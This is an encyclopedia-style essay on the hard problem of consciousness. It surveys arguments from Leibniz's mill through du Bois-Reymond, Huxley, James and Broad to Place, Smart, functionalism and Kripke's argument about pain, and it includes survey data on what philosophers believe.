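# The hard problem of consciousness and the claim that qualia cannot be explained in physical terms

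## What qualia are and what a physical explanation would have to do

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why and how physical processes, such as those in a brain, come with experience. A brain takes in light and sound, sorts them, stores some of the results and moves the body. The person whose brain it is also experiences how the light looks and how the sound seems to them. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. They have disagreed for centuries, though not always in these terms, about whether a complete physical account of the world would explain them. Some hold that it would. Others hold that no such account could, however much neuroscience improves, and many of them conclude that experience is nonphysical.

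Seeing a red rose feels different from seeing a yellow one, and hearing a note on a piano feels different from hearing the same note on a tuba. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* introduces the subject with these examples. Pains, itches and hunger also have qualia, and most philosophers would add emotions and moods. It is less clear whether thoughts do, since there may be nothing it is like simply to believe that there is a peach on the kitchen counter. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis brought the word (singular "quale") into its modern use in 1929, applying it to sense-data, the mental items that some philosophers of his day took to be the immediate objects of perception. Writers now apply it to experiences in general.

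The word "qualia" has a thin sense and a loaded one, and people often switch between them. In the thin sense, qualia are the properties of an experience that make up what it is like to have it. David Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, defines them this way and leaves everything else about them open. The loaded sense adds that qualia are intrinsic (an experience has them in itself, not through its relations to other things), private, impossible to put into words, and known without chance of error by the person who has them. Someone can reject all of these additions and still hold that a burn hurts. Most arguments against physicalism need only the thin sense, so objections to the loaded sense do not by themselves answer them. Illusionists, who hold that qualia do not exist but seem to, doubt that the thin sense can be separated from the loaded one.

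A creature that has any experience is phenomenally conscious. In the phrase Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974, there is something it is like to be that creature.

### The easy problems and the hard problem

The name "hard problem" comes from Chalmers's 1995 article *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which contrasts it with a group of problems he called easy. Suppose a driver sees a red traffic light, says "red" to her passenger and brakes. Light of long wavelength falls on her retina and excites some kinds of cone cell more than others. Cells further along compare the cone signals to distinguish this light from an amber or a green one. Her visual system classes it as red. Attention picks it out from the shop signs around it, her brain combines it with what she remembers about junctions, and the information reaches the systems that control speech and movement. She can report the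 light and also that she saw it.

Chalmers called some problems of consciousness easy because it is clear what a solution would look like. They are the problems of explaining how people discriminate and react to stimuli, integrate information, report mental states, access their own internal states, focus attention and deliberately control behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. Each concerns a function, by which he means any causal role in producing behaviour, and explaining a function means finding the mechanism that performs it. Neuroscientists do not fully understand any of these functions, and Chalmers guessed that the details would take a century or two.

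Even if scientists found every one of these mechanisms in the driver, it seems we could still ask why all this activity comes with the look of red, when it might have gone on "in the dark". Chalmers argues that this is a real question by comparing it with one about genes. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but asks why it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", which just means something that stores and transmits that information. A person who accepts that the driver's brain discriminates, integrates and reports the light, but asks why she experiences it, has not obviously made the same kind of mistake.

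He raises the same question about working scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, a content becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to many specialised systems at once. If Baars is right, this explains how the driver can brake for the light, talk about it and remember it, but not why wide availability should feel like anything. The theory has since gained much neural detail, but Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) still describe it in their review of the field, *Consciousness science*, as primarily a theory of access, that is, of how contents become available for report and control.

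The philosopher Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, disagrees that there is a question left over and calls the hard problem "a chimera". He would rather ask what happens after a content reaches consciousness, and he expects a detailed answer to dissolve the puzzle. He had earlier drawn a comparison with vitalism, the old doctrine that living things need a non-physical principle. A vitalist might have insisted on a "hard problem" of life, and would have been wrong. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could carry out functions such as growth and reproduction, and once biologists showed that they could, nothing else about life needed explaining. In the driver's case, something else does seem to need explaining. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it does not prove that the extra thing is what it seems to be. Chalmers concedes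 that both sides usually run out of arguments around this point and fall back on intuition.

### What physicalism requires

Physicalism, which older texts call materialism, is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts. For example, the arrangement and motion of a lake's molecules determine whether it is frozen, so nobody could thaw it without changing that arrangement or motion. Physicalists think the driver's experience is fixed in the same way, so nobody could take away the look of red without physically changing her brain or her surroundings.

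A priori deduction is reasoning to a conclusion without further observation. On the usual view, a perfect reasoner who had the concept of water and a complete description of the molecules in a lake, including how they flow, freeze and dissolve salt, could work out that the lake contains water without visiting it.

Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the widest sense, even under other laws of nature. A universe with gravity twice as strong is possible in this sense, though our laws exclude it. Saul Kripke argued that since water is in fact H2O, it could not have been anything else, even in this sense. Some other clear liquid could have filled the lakes, he held, but it would not have been water. Yet chemists had to find out by experiment that water is H2O. So a truth can be necessary, holding in every possible world, even though nobody could have reached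 it by reflection alone.

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A hand jerks back from a hot pan because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor nerves fire, and the nerves fire because heat excites receptors in the skin. This chain of physical causes has no gap for a non-physical pain to fill. Closure does not entail physicalism, since there could be non-physical things that have no effect on physical ones. But it is a problem for the view that pain is non-physical and also moves the hand.

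### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in the world

Chalmers finds one pattern in the main arguments against physicalism. Let P be all the microphysical truths about the world, and let Q be some truth about experience, for instance that the driver is experiencing red.

1. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce Q from P a priori.
2. If Q does not follow from P a priori, then P could have been true without Q.
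3. If P could have been true without Q, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The failure of deduction in line 1 is an epistemic gap, a gap in what one can know or explain from the physical facts, whereas the conclusion is that there is an ontological gap, a difference in what exists. Some philosophers defend line 1 by arguing that physical theories describe only structure and function. Others appeal to zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people with no experience, or to Mary, an imagined scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. Arguments from the unity of experience, such as the driver's seeing the light and hearing the engine together, are rather different.

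The example of water bears on line 2. Water is necessarily H2O, though nobody could know this a priori, and a physicalist can suggest that the same goes for the look of red and some state of the brain. Chalmers replies that the cases differ. He argues that chemists needed experiments only because they lacked a full physical description of the world, from which they could have deduced that water is H2O. Even a full description, he argues, would not settle whether the look of red is a brain state. The physicalist must then accept an identity that follows from nothing more basic, whereas elsewhere in science such a connection counts as a fundamental law between two distinct things. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that truths about water follow a priori from physics. If they are right, much of the contrast disappears, and the gap for experience looks less special.

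People who reject the argument object to different steps in it, and people who accept it disagree about what experience does in the physical world. Chalmers sorts the positions into six types based on these differences.

| Type | Position | Epistemic gap? | Ontological gap? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explaining the functions explains everything | No, or only an apparent one | No | Seems to deny something evident |
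| B | Experiences are physical states, thought of under a different concept | Yes, and it will stay | No | Needs an identity that nothing else explains |
| C | The gap will close, at least in principle | For now | No | Has to say what kind of physical fact could close it |
| D | Interactionism: non-physical experience affects the brain | Yes | Yes | Conflicts with causal closure |
| E | Epiphenomenalism: experience has no physical effects | Yes | Yes | Pain never moves the hand |
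| F | Consciousness, or something that gives rise to it, is the inner nature of matter | Yes, for physics as it stands | Yes, on most versions | Has to say how tiny ingredients make up one mind |

Type A includes people who say that consciousness does not exist and many functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role. Chalmers thinks these two groups differ only in wording, since both accept the functions and nothing further. But a functionalist can also be type B, if she thinks that the link between experience and causal role is a scientific discovery and doesn't follow from the meaning of the words. Chalmers considers type C unstable because its defenders end up adopting one of the other types when asked how the gap will be closed. Type F is hard to classify as physicalist or not. Physics describes what matter does and how its parts relate, and if matter also has an inner nature,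 that nature could be called physical or nonphysical. Chalmers thinks types A to C are mistaken and gives some credence to each of the others, but his classification is useful even to people who disagree with him.

### How opinion divides

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, has the best figures on philosophers' views. They invited 7,685 philosophers in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed the questionnaire. The sample leans heavily towards analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, and more than half of respondents worked in the United States. The percentages include everyone who accepts or leans towards an answer, and respondents could endorse more than one.

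| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity with brain states 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, metaphysically possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |

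The most common answer on zombies is the type B answer, which accepts an epistemic gap but denies that an ontological gap follows. The other rows are consistent with this. More philosophers believe in a hard problem than reject physicalism, so unless the samples differ substantially, many physicalists believe in it too. The samples do differ somewhat, because only about a thousand people answered the questions on the hard problem and theories of consciousness, many of whom chose to continue past the required fifty questions. Bourget and Chalmers checked whether this mattered by looking only at people who had received the hard problem question at random. Counting those who skipped it or felt unfamiliar with the issue, 56.0% of that group said yes, compared with 54.6% overall, so including the volunteers made little difference.

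*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of neuroscientists, with 2,657 usable responses collected in April and May 2025. About 64% of respondents agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 38% agreed that neuroscience can explain, or one day will explain, the existence of subjective experience. The sample may not be representative, because the response rate was 1.39% and people interested in the mind were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also rated five statements about mind and brain separately, and the agreement rates add up to more than 200%, so many respondents must have agreed with statements that philosophers treat as rivals. Navarro-Peña and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 232 consciousness researchers, about two-thirds of whom assumed a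 lasting explanatory gap.

Cleeremans and colleagues, who work in the field, count the relation between experience and physical processes among its outstanding puzzles. They think researchers have favoured the functions of consciousness over its felt qualities, partly because functions are easier to study. They suggest the field may not be doing enough to address why being conscious feels like anything at all. They see real progress on which brain systems matter, but also an "uneasy stasis" in the field, where one recent review counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They warn that without further progress, scientists might understand how a brain works and still not know whether its mechanisms have any link to experience.

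One proposal is to study the felt qualities directly. Researchers can map how similar people find various colours and compare that map with a map of similarities among neural responses. A good match might help explain why red looks closer to orange than to green. It is more doubtful that a match would help explain why red looks like anything at all, because Chalmers had already objected to proposals of this kind that one can conceive of any such formal structure in a system that has no experience.

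## 1714 to 1925: early arguments that mechanism leaves feeling out

In section 17 of his *Monadology*, written in 1714, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks the reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. Leibniz says the visitor would see parts pushing other parts but never find anything that explains a perception. He concludes that shapes and motions cannot explain perception, and that one must look for perception in a "simple substance", a thing without parts, which is what he took the soul to be.

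Leibniz told a critic, Pierre Bayle, that a man could build a machine that moved about a city for a while and turned at the right street corners, and that a much greater but still finite mind could build a body that imitated human actions. He needed bodies to be capable of this because he denied that soul and body act on each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that, on his view, my foot moves when I decide to move it because the motion was in the body's programme from the beginning, and I feel pain when I am injured because the pain was in the soul's programme. So the mill is meant to show that mechanism leaves out perception, even if it can account for all behaviour.

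Scholars disagree about how Leibniz gets from the walk through the mill to his conclusion. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some read it as an argument from inexplicability and others as an argument from the unity of the perceiver, who is a single thing, unlike a machine with its many parts. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* reviews three earlier readings and adds a fourth, on the grounds that Leibniz used the mill differently in different places. Most people who cite the mill today have the argument from inexplicability in mind.

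On that reading, an obvious reply is that the visitor may be looking at the wrong level of description. Someone who walked through an enlarged adding machine would see toothed wheels catching on one another but no addition, because addition is something the wheels do together, not a further part. A visitor who noticed that ten steps of one wheel always move the next wheel by one could still work out that the machine adds. Perhaps the same is true of perception.

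The reply shows that failing to see something while walking through the machine proves very little. How much more it shows depends on what we want explained. If perceiving an obstacle just means picking it out and steering round it, a patient visitor with good plans of the machine could work out that it perceives. But if perceiving includes how the obstacle looks to the machine, it is much less clear what the visitor could infer this from, at any level of description. Testing that requires a visitor who can do more than look around.

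### Complete knowledge of the brain's atoms

In August 1872, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, a pioneer in the study of electricity in the body, described such an observer in a lecture to a congress of German scientists and physicians. In the lecture, translated in part as *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, he borrowed the French mathematician Laplace's idea of a mind that knows every force in nature and the position of every particle, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. He called knowledge of a system "astronomical knowledge" if it allows such calculations, like those astronomers make for the planets. In principle, it requires only three readings of the parts' positions, taken a vanishingly short time apart. The differences between successive positions give the velocities, and the change in the velocities gives the forces.

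Du Bois-Reymond held that if we knew the positions and motions of the particles in a muscle or gland as exactly as astronomers know those of the planets, we would understand contraction or secretion as well as we understand an orbit. He thought the same was true of everything material in the brain. We could follow the motions of its atoms as a person did arithmetic, as we could in a calculating machine, or say exactly which molecular motions accompany the pain of an inflamed facial nerve. But we would find only matter in motion, and would have no idea why those motions hurt. He said the first simple creature to feel pleasure or pain already posed the whole problem, so there was no need to bring in Mozart or Shakespeare. An observer with this knowledge could fully understand a person in dreamless sleep, but not once the first faint image of a dream appeared. He concluded "Ignorabimus", Latin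 for "we will not know".

He had two reasons for saying "never" rather than "not yet". The first was the conservation of energy, which physicists had established a generation earlier. He argued that the whole effect of a motion is more motion or stored energy, so nothing is left over to produce a sensation. The second was that atoms, he held, are indifferent to where they are and how they move, and he could not conceive how a crowd of them could jointly come to feel. He added that giving each atom a consciousness would not help, because the person's single consciousness would still need explaining.

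Neither reason is decisive. The first assumes that a sensation is something additional to the motion. A physicalist who says that the pain is the motion, or some pattern in it, doesn't need any energy to be left over. The second shows only what du Bois-Reymond could conceive. A better argument, close to both, is that one can derive only more facts about positions, motions and forces from facts of that kind. Pecere (2020), in *Reconsidering the ignorabimus*, judges this logically identical to Chalmers's argument that physics describes only structure and dynamics. If that is right, it also answers an objection made at the time by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and others, that du Bois-Reymond had tied science to a narrow mechanics which later discoveries might overtake. They did overtake it, but physics still describes how measurable quantities depend on one another and change over time.

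Du Bois-Reymond did not conclude that sensation was nonphysical. He imagined someone putting together all the atoms that made up Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon, each in its place and with its proper velocity. The new Caesar would have the same sensations, ambitions and memories as the old one, but the mind that assembled him would still not understand how the atoms produced them. In the terms introduced earlier, this is an epistemic gap without an ontological one. As Pecere points out, du Bois-Reymond explicitly separated the question of whether matter produces mental phenomena from the question of whether we can understand how. He would not call himself a materialist either, because he thought the nature of matter was just as unknowable.

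The philosopher Friedrich Lange, who praised the lecture, added a thought experiment. He imagined two worlds with the same history and the same human gestures and sounds, except that in one of them nobody feels or thinks anything. He wrote that Laplace's formula would be the same for both. A century later, philosophers called people like those in the unfeeling world zombies.

### Animals and people as conscious automata

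In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that the motions of the brain account for everything a body does, which leaves nothing for feeling to do. He began with frogs. A frog without the front part of its brain croaks every time someone strokes a certain part of its back, and never croaks otherwise. It can also swim, and it will avoid a book in the way of its jump.

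Huxley then described a former French sergeant with a brain injury, whom a physician named Mesnet had studied. Every two to four weeks the man entered an abnormal state for fifteen to thirty hours, during which he did not react to pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water. Yet he dressed, smoked, and wrote a letter to his general recommending himself for a medal. When someone pulled away the sheet he was writing on, he continued at the same point on the one below. This happened several times, so his last sheet held only his signature. He then went through the motions of rereading the letter, making corrections on the blank paper where the words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the man was conscious, but he thought the frogs made it reasonable to suppose that he was unconscious.

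Descartes had held that animals are machines with no consciousness. Huxley agreed that they are machines but thought they were conscious, because they have, in a less developed form, the part of the brain on which consciousness seems to depend in us, and he doubted that anything so complex had appeared suddenly in a single species. He argued that a pin in the skin proves that events in the nervous system cause sensations, but he saw no evidence of causation in the other direction. He suggested that an animal's consciousness influences its body no more than a locomotive's steam-whistle influences its engine. He believed that the same was true of people, so that the feeling of willing an action is only a sign of the brain state that causes it. "We are conscious automata", he wrote. He still denied being a materialist, because he could not conceive of matter without a mind to picture it.

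The frogs and the sergeant are weak support for this. At most they show that a body can do complicated things without consciousness, not that consciousness does nothing when it is present, just as the existence of an autopilot does not show that the pilot never flies the plane. William James also noticed that the argument can be reversed. Other writers of the time started from human beings, whose intelligent actions seem to be guided by feeling, and inferred that even a spinal cord that acts intelligently must have some dim feeling.

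Causal closure gives a much better reason for Huxley's view. The mathematician W. K. Clifford relied on it when he wrote that the physical world "gets along entirely by itself". He held that a complete series of physical steps connects the light entering an eye to the movement of a hand. He compared inserting an act of will into this series to thinking that friendship between the stoker and the guard holds the two halves of a train together. James pointed out in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that, on this view, if we knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings thoroughly, we could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning that he had any thoughts. If his thoughts were nonphysical, they would then have made no difference to the manuscript, unless each mark had two sufficient causes.

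James's word for consciousness on this view was "epiphenomenon", which doctors at the time used for a symptom that accompanies a disease but does not contribute to it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If feelings have no effects, they do not even cause one another, a consequence James thought only the philosopher Shadworth Hodgson had stated openly. Hodgson compared feelings to the colours on the surface of a mosaic, where each stone is held in place by other stones and never by their colours. For example, the brain event that accompanies hearing good news would cause another brain event, which joy would accompany, but hearing the news would not itself cause the joy.

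Closure leads to epiphenomenalism only if feelings are not themselves physical events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument therefore gives dualists a reason to become epiphenomenalists but does not support dualism itself. Someone who identifies feelings with events in the brain can accept closure and still say that pain moves the hand. Few people took this position in the 1870s, because nearly everyone in the debate agreed that feelings and nerve processes were about as different as two things could be.

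### James's argument from pleasure and pain

As a medical student in 1869, James began an essay in favour of the automaton theory, but gave it up when he realised he had no evidence for it. Ten years later, he argued in *Are We Automata?* that the evidence was against the theory, and he repeated the argument in 1890 with some additions.

One addition addressed the complaint that nobody can imagine how a thought could move a molecule. A contemporary had challenged readers to picture the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James agreed that this was hard, but argued that since David Hume's criticism of causation it had been equally hard to picture anything binding them. If we accept that we can't picture how one molecule acts on another, we can't use the same difficulty to rule out an idea acting on molecules.

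James's broadest argument was that consciousness in general is useful. He thought the human brain is so delicately balanced that a slight impression can tip it into any of a number of actions, wise or foolish, as if it were throwing dice. Consciousness could load the dice by strengthening some tendencies and checking others. This would explain why we are most conscious when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and least conscious of what we do by habit. But in 1879 James conceded that better knowledge might show that an unstable brain can act appropriately on average without help. This is a large concession, because learning and inhibition are themselves brain processes, and they make some actions more likely than others without any obvious need for a separate consciousness.

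The argument from pleasure and pain is narrower, and philosophers still discuss it. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, restates it in roughly the following steps.

1. What is good for us mostly feels pleasant, and what is bad for us mostly feels unpleasant. Burns, suffocation and hunger are disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are agreeable.
2. If pleasure and pain affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and, in James's estimate, live four or five minutes.
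3. If they do not affect behaviour, there is no such explanation. Burning might have been a thrill and every breath an agony, and animals would have behaved and bred exactly as they do.
4. So it is more likely that pleasure and pain have effects.

James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but he thought they all involved experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Borrowing a remark from the physiologist Fick, he said that if rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or we would have evolved to drink it safely.

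The usual reply is that selection acts on brain states, and feelings are a by-product of those states. Animals whose brains made them pull away from fire survived. If the same brain states also cause pain, then pain spread through the population without having any effect of its own. Frank Jackson gave this reply in 1982 and compared feelings to the weight of a polar bear's coat. Selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy, so polar bears have heavy coats although the weight is no use to them.

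Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, answers that James understood by-products and had ways of recognising them. James took the paralysing fear of heights to be one, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. The pains and pleasures connected with survival, by contrast, are much the same in everyone and form an intricate order. Almost anyone would find passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips, for example. Biologists treat this sort of complexity as a sign of selection even when they don't know what a trait is for.

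Klein is right about James, but James's argument does not quite defeat the epiphenomenalist's reply. If selection produced an intricate order of brain states, and each brain state causes its own feeling by a fixed law, the feelings will have an intricate order too, even though selection did not act on them. But the epiphenomenalist cannot explain in this way why the states that make us withdraw cause pain and not pleasure. He has to accept it as a lucky fact about the laws of nature, and that luck matters again when we ask whether beliefs about experience can be trusted.

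Physicalists appear to be better off. If pain is a brain state, then selecting the brain state is selecting the pain, and the pain has all the brain state's effects, so there is no separate feeling that could have failed to match. Robinson doubts that this settles the matter, because nobody can know a priori which brain state is pain. For all we can tell from the physical facts, the state that makes us withdraw might have turned out to be pleasure. A physicalist can answer that identities do not need explaining, or, if she is a functionalist, that nothing would count as pain unless it tended to make us withdraw. The first answer will satisfy only people who think experiences can be identical to brain states even if we could not deduce that they are.

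Robinson credits Joseph Corabi with raising a similar difficulty for interactionists, who say that nonphysical pain acts on the brain. The laws of nature might have made pain attract animals and pleasure repel them. Selection would then have favoured animals that found food painful and sought it out. James's second step therefore assumes that pain repels. This assumption seems reasonable, but it means that selection alone does not explain the match for anyone. Robinson is not persuaded that epiphenomenalism is false, but still calls James's argument formidable because epiphenomenalists need to answer it.

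The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent defends James's argument. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) finds it implausible that consciousness would be so finely tuned to look like a survival mechanism if it were a by-product with no effects. He also thinks that the existence of experience does not follow from physics, so he cannot accept the physicalist's answer. He puts the probability of undiscovered physical laws connected with consciousness at about one in five. But he concedes that he is still struggling even to sketch a model in which consciousness has effects and which explains why it is so well adapted. He also concedes that any new effect would have to be very subtle, because present physics describes living creatures very well and nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly.

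### Broad's archangel

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), the English philosopher C. D. Broad returned to the question of what a perfect observer could work out. He compared a clock with silver chloride. A person who had never seen a clock could predict how one behaves from a description of its parts and the general laws of motion. But as far as chemists then knew, they could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it, not by studying silver and chlorine separately. Broad called such properties emergent. They depend entirely on what a thing is made of and how its parts are arranged, but nobody could deduce them from how the parts behave elsewhere.

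Chemistry might have seemed emergent only because chemists could not see atoms or do the calculations, so Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can perceive the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. He could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not predict that these changes would come with the particular smell of ammonia, or with any smell at all, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

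Broad reasoned that some concepts can come only from experience. Anyone who understands space and motion can describe a movement that nobody has ever made by giving its direction and speed. But someone who had never seen sky-blue could not form the concept of it by thinking about colour in general or about the other colours they had seen. So the archangel may know every vibration in the nerves and still be unable to form the thought that ammonia has this particular smell.

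This explains why the archangel could not predict which smell it would be. It gives less support to the claim that he could not predict that there would be a smell at all, since he might have the general concept of smell from other substances. A physicalist can also accept that he lacks a concept but deny that he lacks a fact, because the smell might be one of the nerve processes he already knows about, which he has not experienced as we do. The same dispute arose again in 1982 over a similar character, Jackson's colour scientist Mary.

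Broad did not think that living things raised the same problem. He took seriously the idea that breathing and reproduction were emergent, and said nobody could rule it out in advance. But breathing is a movement, and we can describe it completely without mentioning how anything looks, smells or feels. Since we can predict the movements of some complicated things, such as clocks, it is always possible that breathing seems unpredictable only because we don't know enough about the body's fine structure or cannot do the mathematics. He thought this could not be true of the smell of ammonia, because the archangel already knows the structure and can do the mathematics. As Broad had allowed might happen, later chemistry and biology largely did without special laws for compounds or living bodies. Quantum mechanics explained how atoms bond, and molecular biology explained much of how organisms reproduce.

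## 1956 to 1978: sensations as brain states, and the first modern objections

In the 1950s, several philosophers argued that pains are simply events in the brain, a view that had few supporters in the 1870s. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place agreed with the behaviourists that wanting or believing something is being disposed to act in certain ways. But he thought pains and mental images were inner events, and he asked whether anyone who admits this has to be a dualist.

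Place's answer depended on two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" may also be true, but nobody could know it without looking. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" was like the sentence about the table. It could be true even though a person can describe her pain without knowing that she has a brain, and even though there is no contradiction in saying that she is in pain while nothing is happening in her head. Similarly, there is no contradiction in saying that a man has a table but no packing case, even if his table is in fact a packing case.

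Place's closest comparison was with lightning. We never see electric charges however carefully we watch a flash, just as a person who attends to her pain never finds nerve impulses. Yet physicists say that lightning is a motion of electric charges and nothing more. Two things aren't identical just because they always occur together. The tides vary with the moon, for example, but nobody thinks they are the moon. Place suggested that we accept the identity in the case of lightning because the moving charges explain why observers report a flash. By the same standard, we could identify an experience with a brain process once that process explained what the person reports about her experience.

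Some people doubted that a brain process could explain an after-image, such as the greenish patch someone sees on a white wall after staring at a red square. Nothing on the wall or in her brain has turned green, so the patch seemed to be something nonphysical. Place replied that there is no green object. He called the mistake behind the objection the "phenomenological fallacy", which is to think that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a kind of inner cinema screen. He took the person to be saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at something green, so a physiologist only has to show that her brain is doing what it normally does then.

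This gets rid of the green object, but it may not get rid of the look of green. Explaining why people give the reports they do would solve one of the problems Chalmers later called easy, but not the hard one.

### Smart's case for the identity theory

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, explained why he wanted to identify sensations with brain processes. He expected scientists to explain everything else about living things in physical terms, and he found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the only exception. If sensations were nonphysical, basic laws of nature would have to connect them to the brain. Smart expected new basic laws to concern simple things such as particles, and could not believe in one that connected a sensation to billions of neurons arranged in a particular way. He called such sensations "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the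 philosopher Herbert Feigl, because they would hang loose from the rest of the laws of nature.

Smart did not think an experiment could settle the matter. Experiments can show that pain depends on the brain and not the heart, but they cannot show whether pain is a brain process or a further effect of one. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of the naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves a great many facts unexplained, and scientists rightly ignore it. The comparison is good as long as we have no independent reason to believe in nonphysical sensations. Dualists think we have one, and Smart accepted that simplicity could be used to settle the question only if their arguments fail.

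The objection that worried J. J. C. Smart most came from the philosopher Max Black. People could discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star because they had two ways of picking out the planet, by where it appears at dawn and by where it appears at dusk. To discover that a sensation is a brain process, we also need a way of picking out the sensation that does not mention the brain, and we seem to pick it out by how it feels. But then the feeling looks like a nonphysical property of the brain process, so the theory would still leave us with nonphysical properties even if it got rid of nonphysical things.

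Smart replied that we can report a sensation without mentioning any such property. When a person says that she sees an orange after-image, she means roughly that something is going on that is like what goes on when she is awake, has her eyes open and really sees an orange in good light. He called these words "topic-neutral" because they leave open whether what is going on is physical. In the same way, a person can truly say that someone is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor.

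The reply works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart was not sure they can. This is probably the lesser difficulty, since people often see a family resemblance between two faces but cannot describe it. A greater difficulty is that the translation leaves out what orange looks like. If oranges had always looked to someone the way limes look to everyone else, she could still use the same words and be right.

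### Functionalism

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different problem for the identity theory. If pain is a particular state of the human brain, a creature that cannot be in that state cannot be in pain. An octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours, seems able to feel pain, and a creature from another planet with no neurons might feel it too. It would be surprising if all of them shared one physical state. But they might each have some state that injury causes and that makes them protect themselves and avoid whatever hurt them. Functionalists define pain by this causal role. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that many different physical states could fill the role.

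Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It has two internal states. In state 1, a ten-cent coin gets you a Coke, while a five-cent coin only puts the machine into state 2. In state 2, a five-cent coin gets you a Coke, a ten-cent coin gets you a Coke and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. These rules form a table that fully specifies what the two states do, but not whether they consist of gears or circuits. On Putnam's early version of functionalism, a similar but far longer table describes a person, and each of her mental states is one of the states in the table.

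Other functionalists define mental states together, by what causes them and what they cause. Suppose our whole theory of pain were that skin damage causes it, that it makes people say "ouch" and worry, and that worry wrinkles the brow. Being in pain would then mean being in a state that skin damage causes, and that causes both "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. The definition doesn't use the word "pain" or "worry". Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that met this definition and felt nothing. Functionalists have to hope that a much richer theory of psychology would avoid this problem.

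An identity theorist could reply that wood and metal can have the same temperature although they are different materials, because their molecules have the same average energy. Perhaps humans and octopuses also share some physical property. Block answers that it is hard to think of any physical property that every possible Coke machine in state 2 would share. The identity theorist could instead say that pain is one state in humans and another in octopuses. But then the obvious explanation for why both states are pain is that they play the same role, which is most of what functionalists wanted. Functionalism is still compatible with physicalism, because the physical facts could determine which roles a creature's states play.

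### Kripke's argument about pain

Place and Smart believed that pain is a brain process but might not have been one. Kripke argued that nobody can consistently believe both, in lectures he gave in 1970 that were published as the book *Naming and Necessity* in 1980. His example was the supposed identity of pain with the stimulation of C-fibres. These are thin nerve fibres outside the brain, and Kripke admitted to knowing almost nothing about them, but his argument would apply equally to any brain state.

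1. The name "Benjamin Franklin" refers to the same man whatever possible situation we are discussing. "The inventor of bifocals" does not, since someone else might have invented them. Kripke calls expressions like the name rigid designators.
2. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible situation, because a thing cannot fail to be itself. So a true identity statement that uses two of them is necessarily true.
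3. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could exist without the other.
4. But it seems that either could exist without the other. An identity theorist has to explain why this seems possible if it isn't.
5. "Heat is molecular motion" is also necessary and also seems as if it could have been false, but here we can explain why. We pick out heat by the feeling it gives us, and molecules could have moved without giving anyone that feeling. People who think they are imagining molecular motion without heat are really imagining it without the feeling of heat.
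6. We cannot say the same about pain. C-fibre stimulation without the feeling of pain would just be C-fibre stimulation without pain, because the feeling is the pain.
7. So the usual explanation fails, and unless there is another, we should conclude that pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

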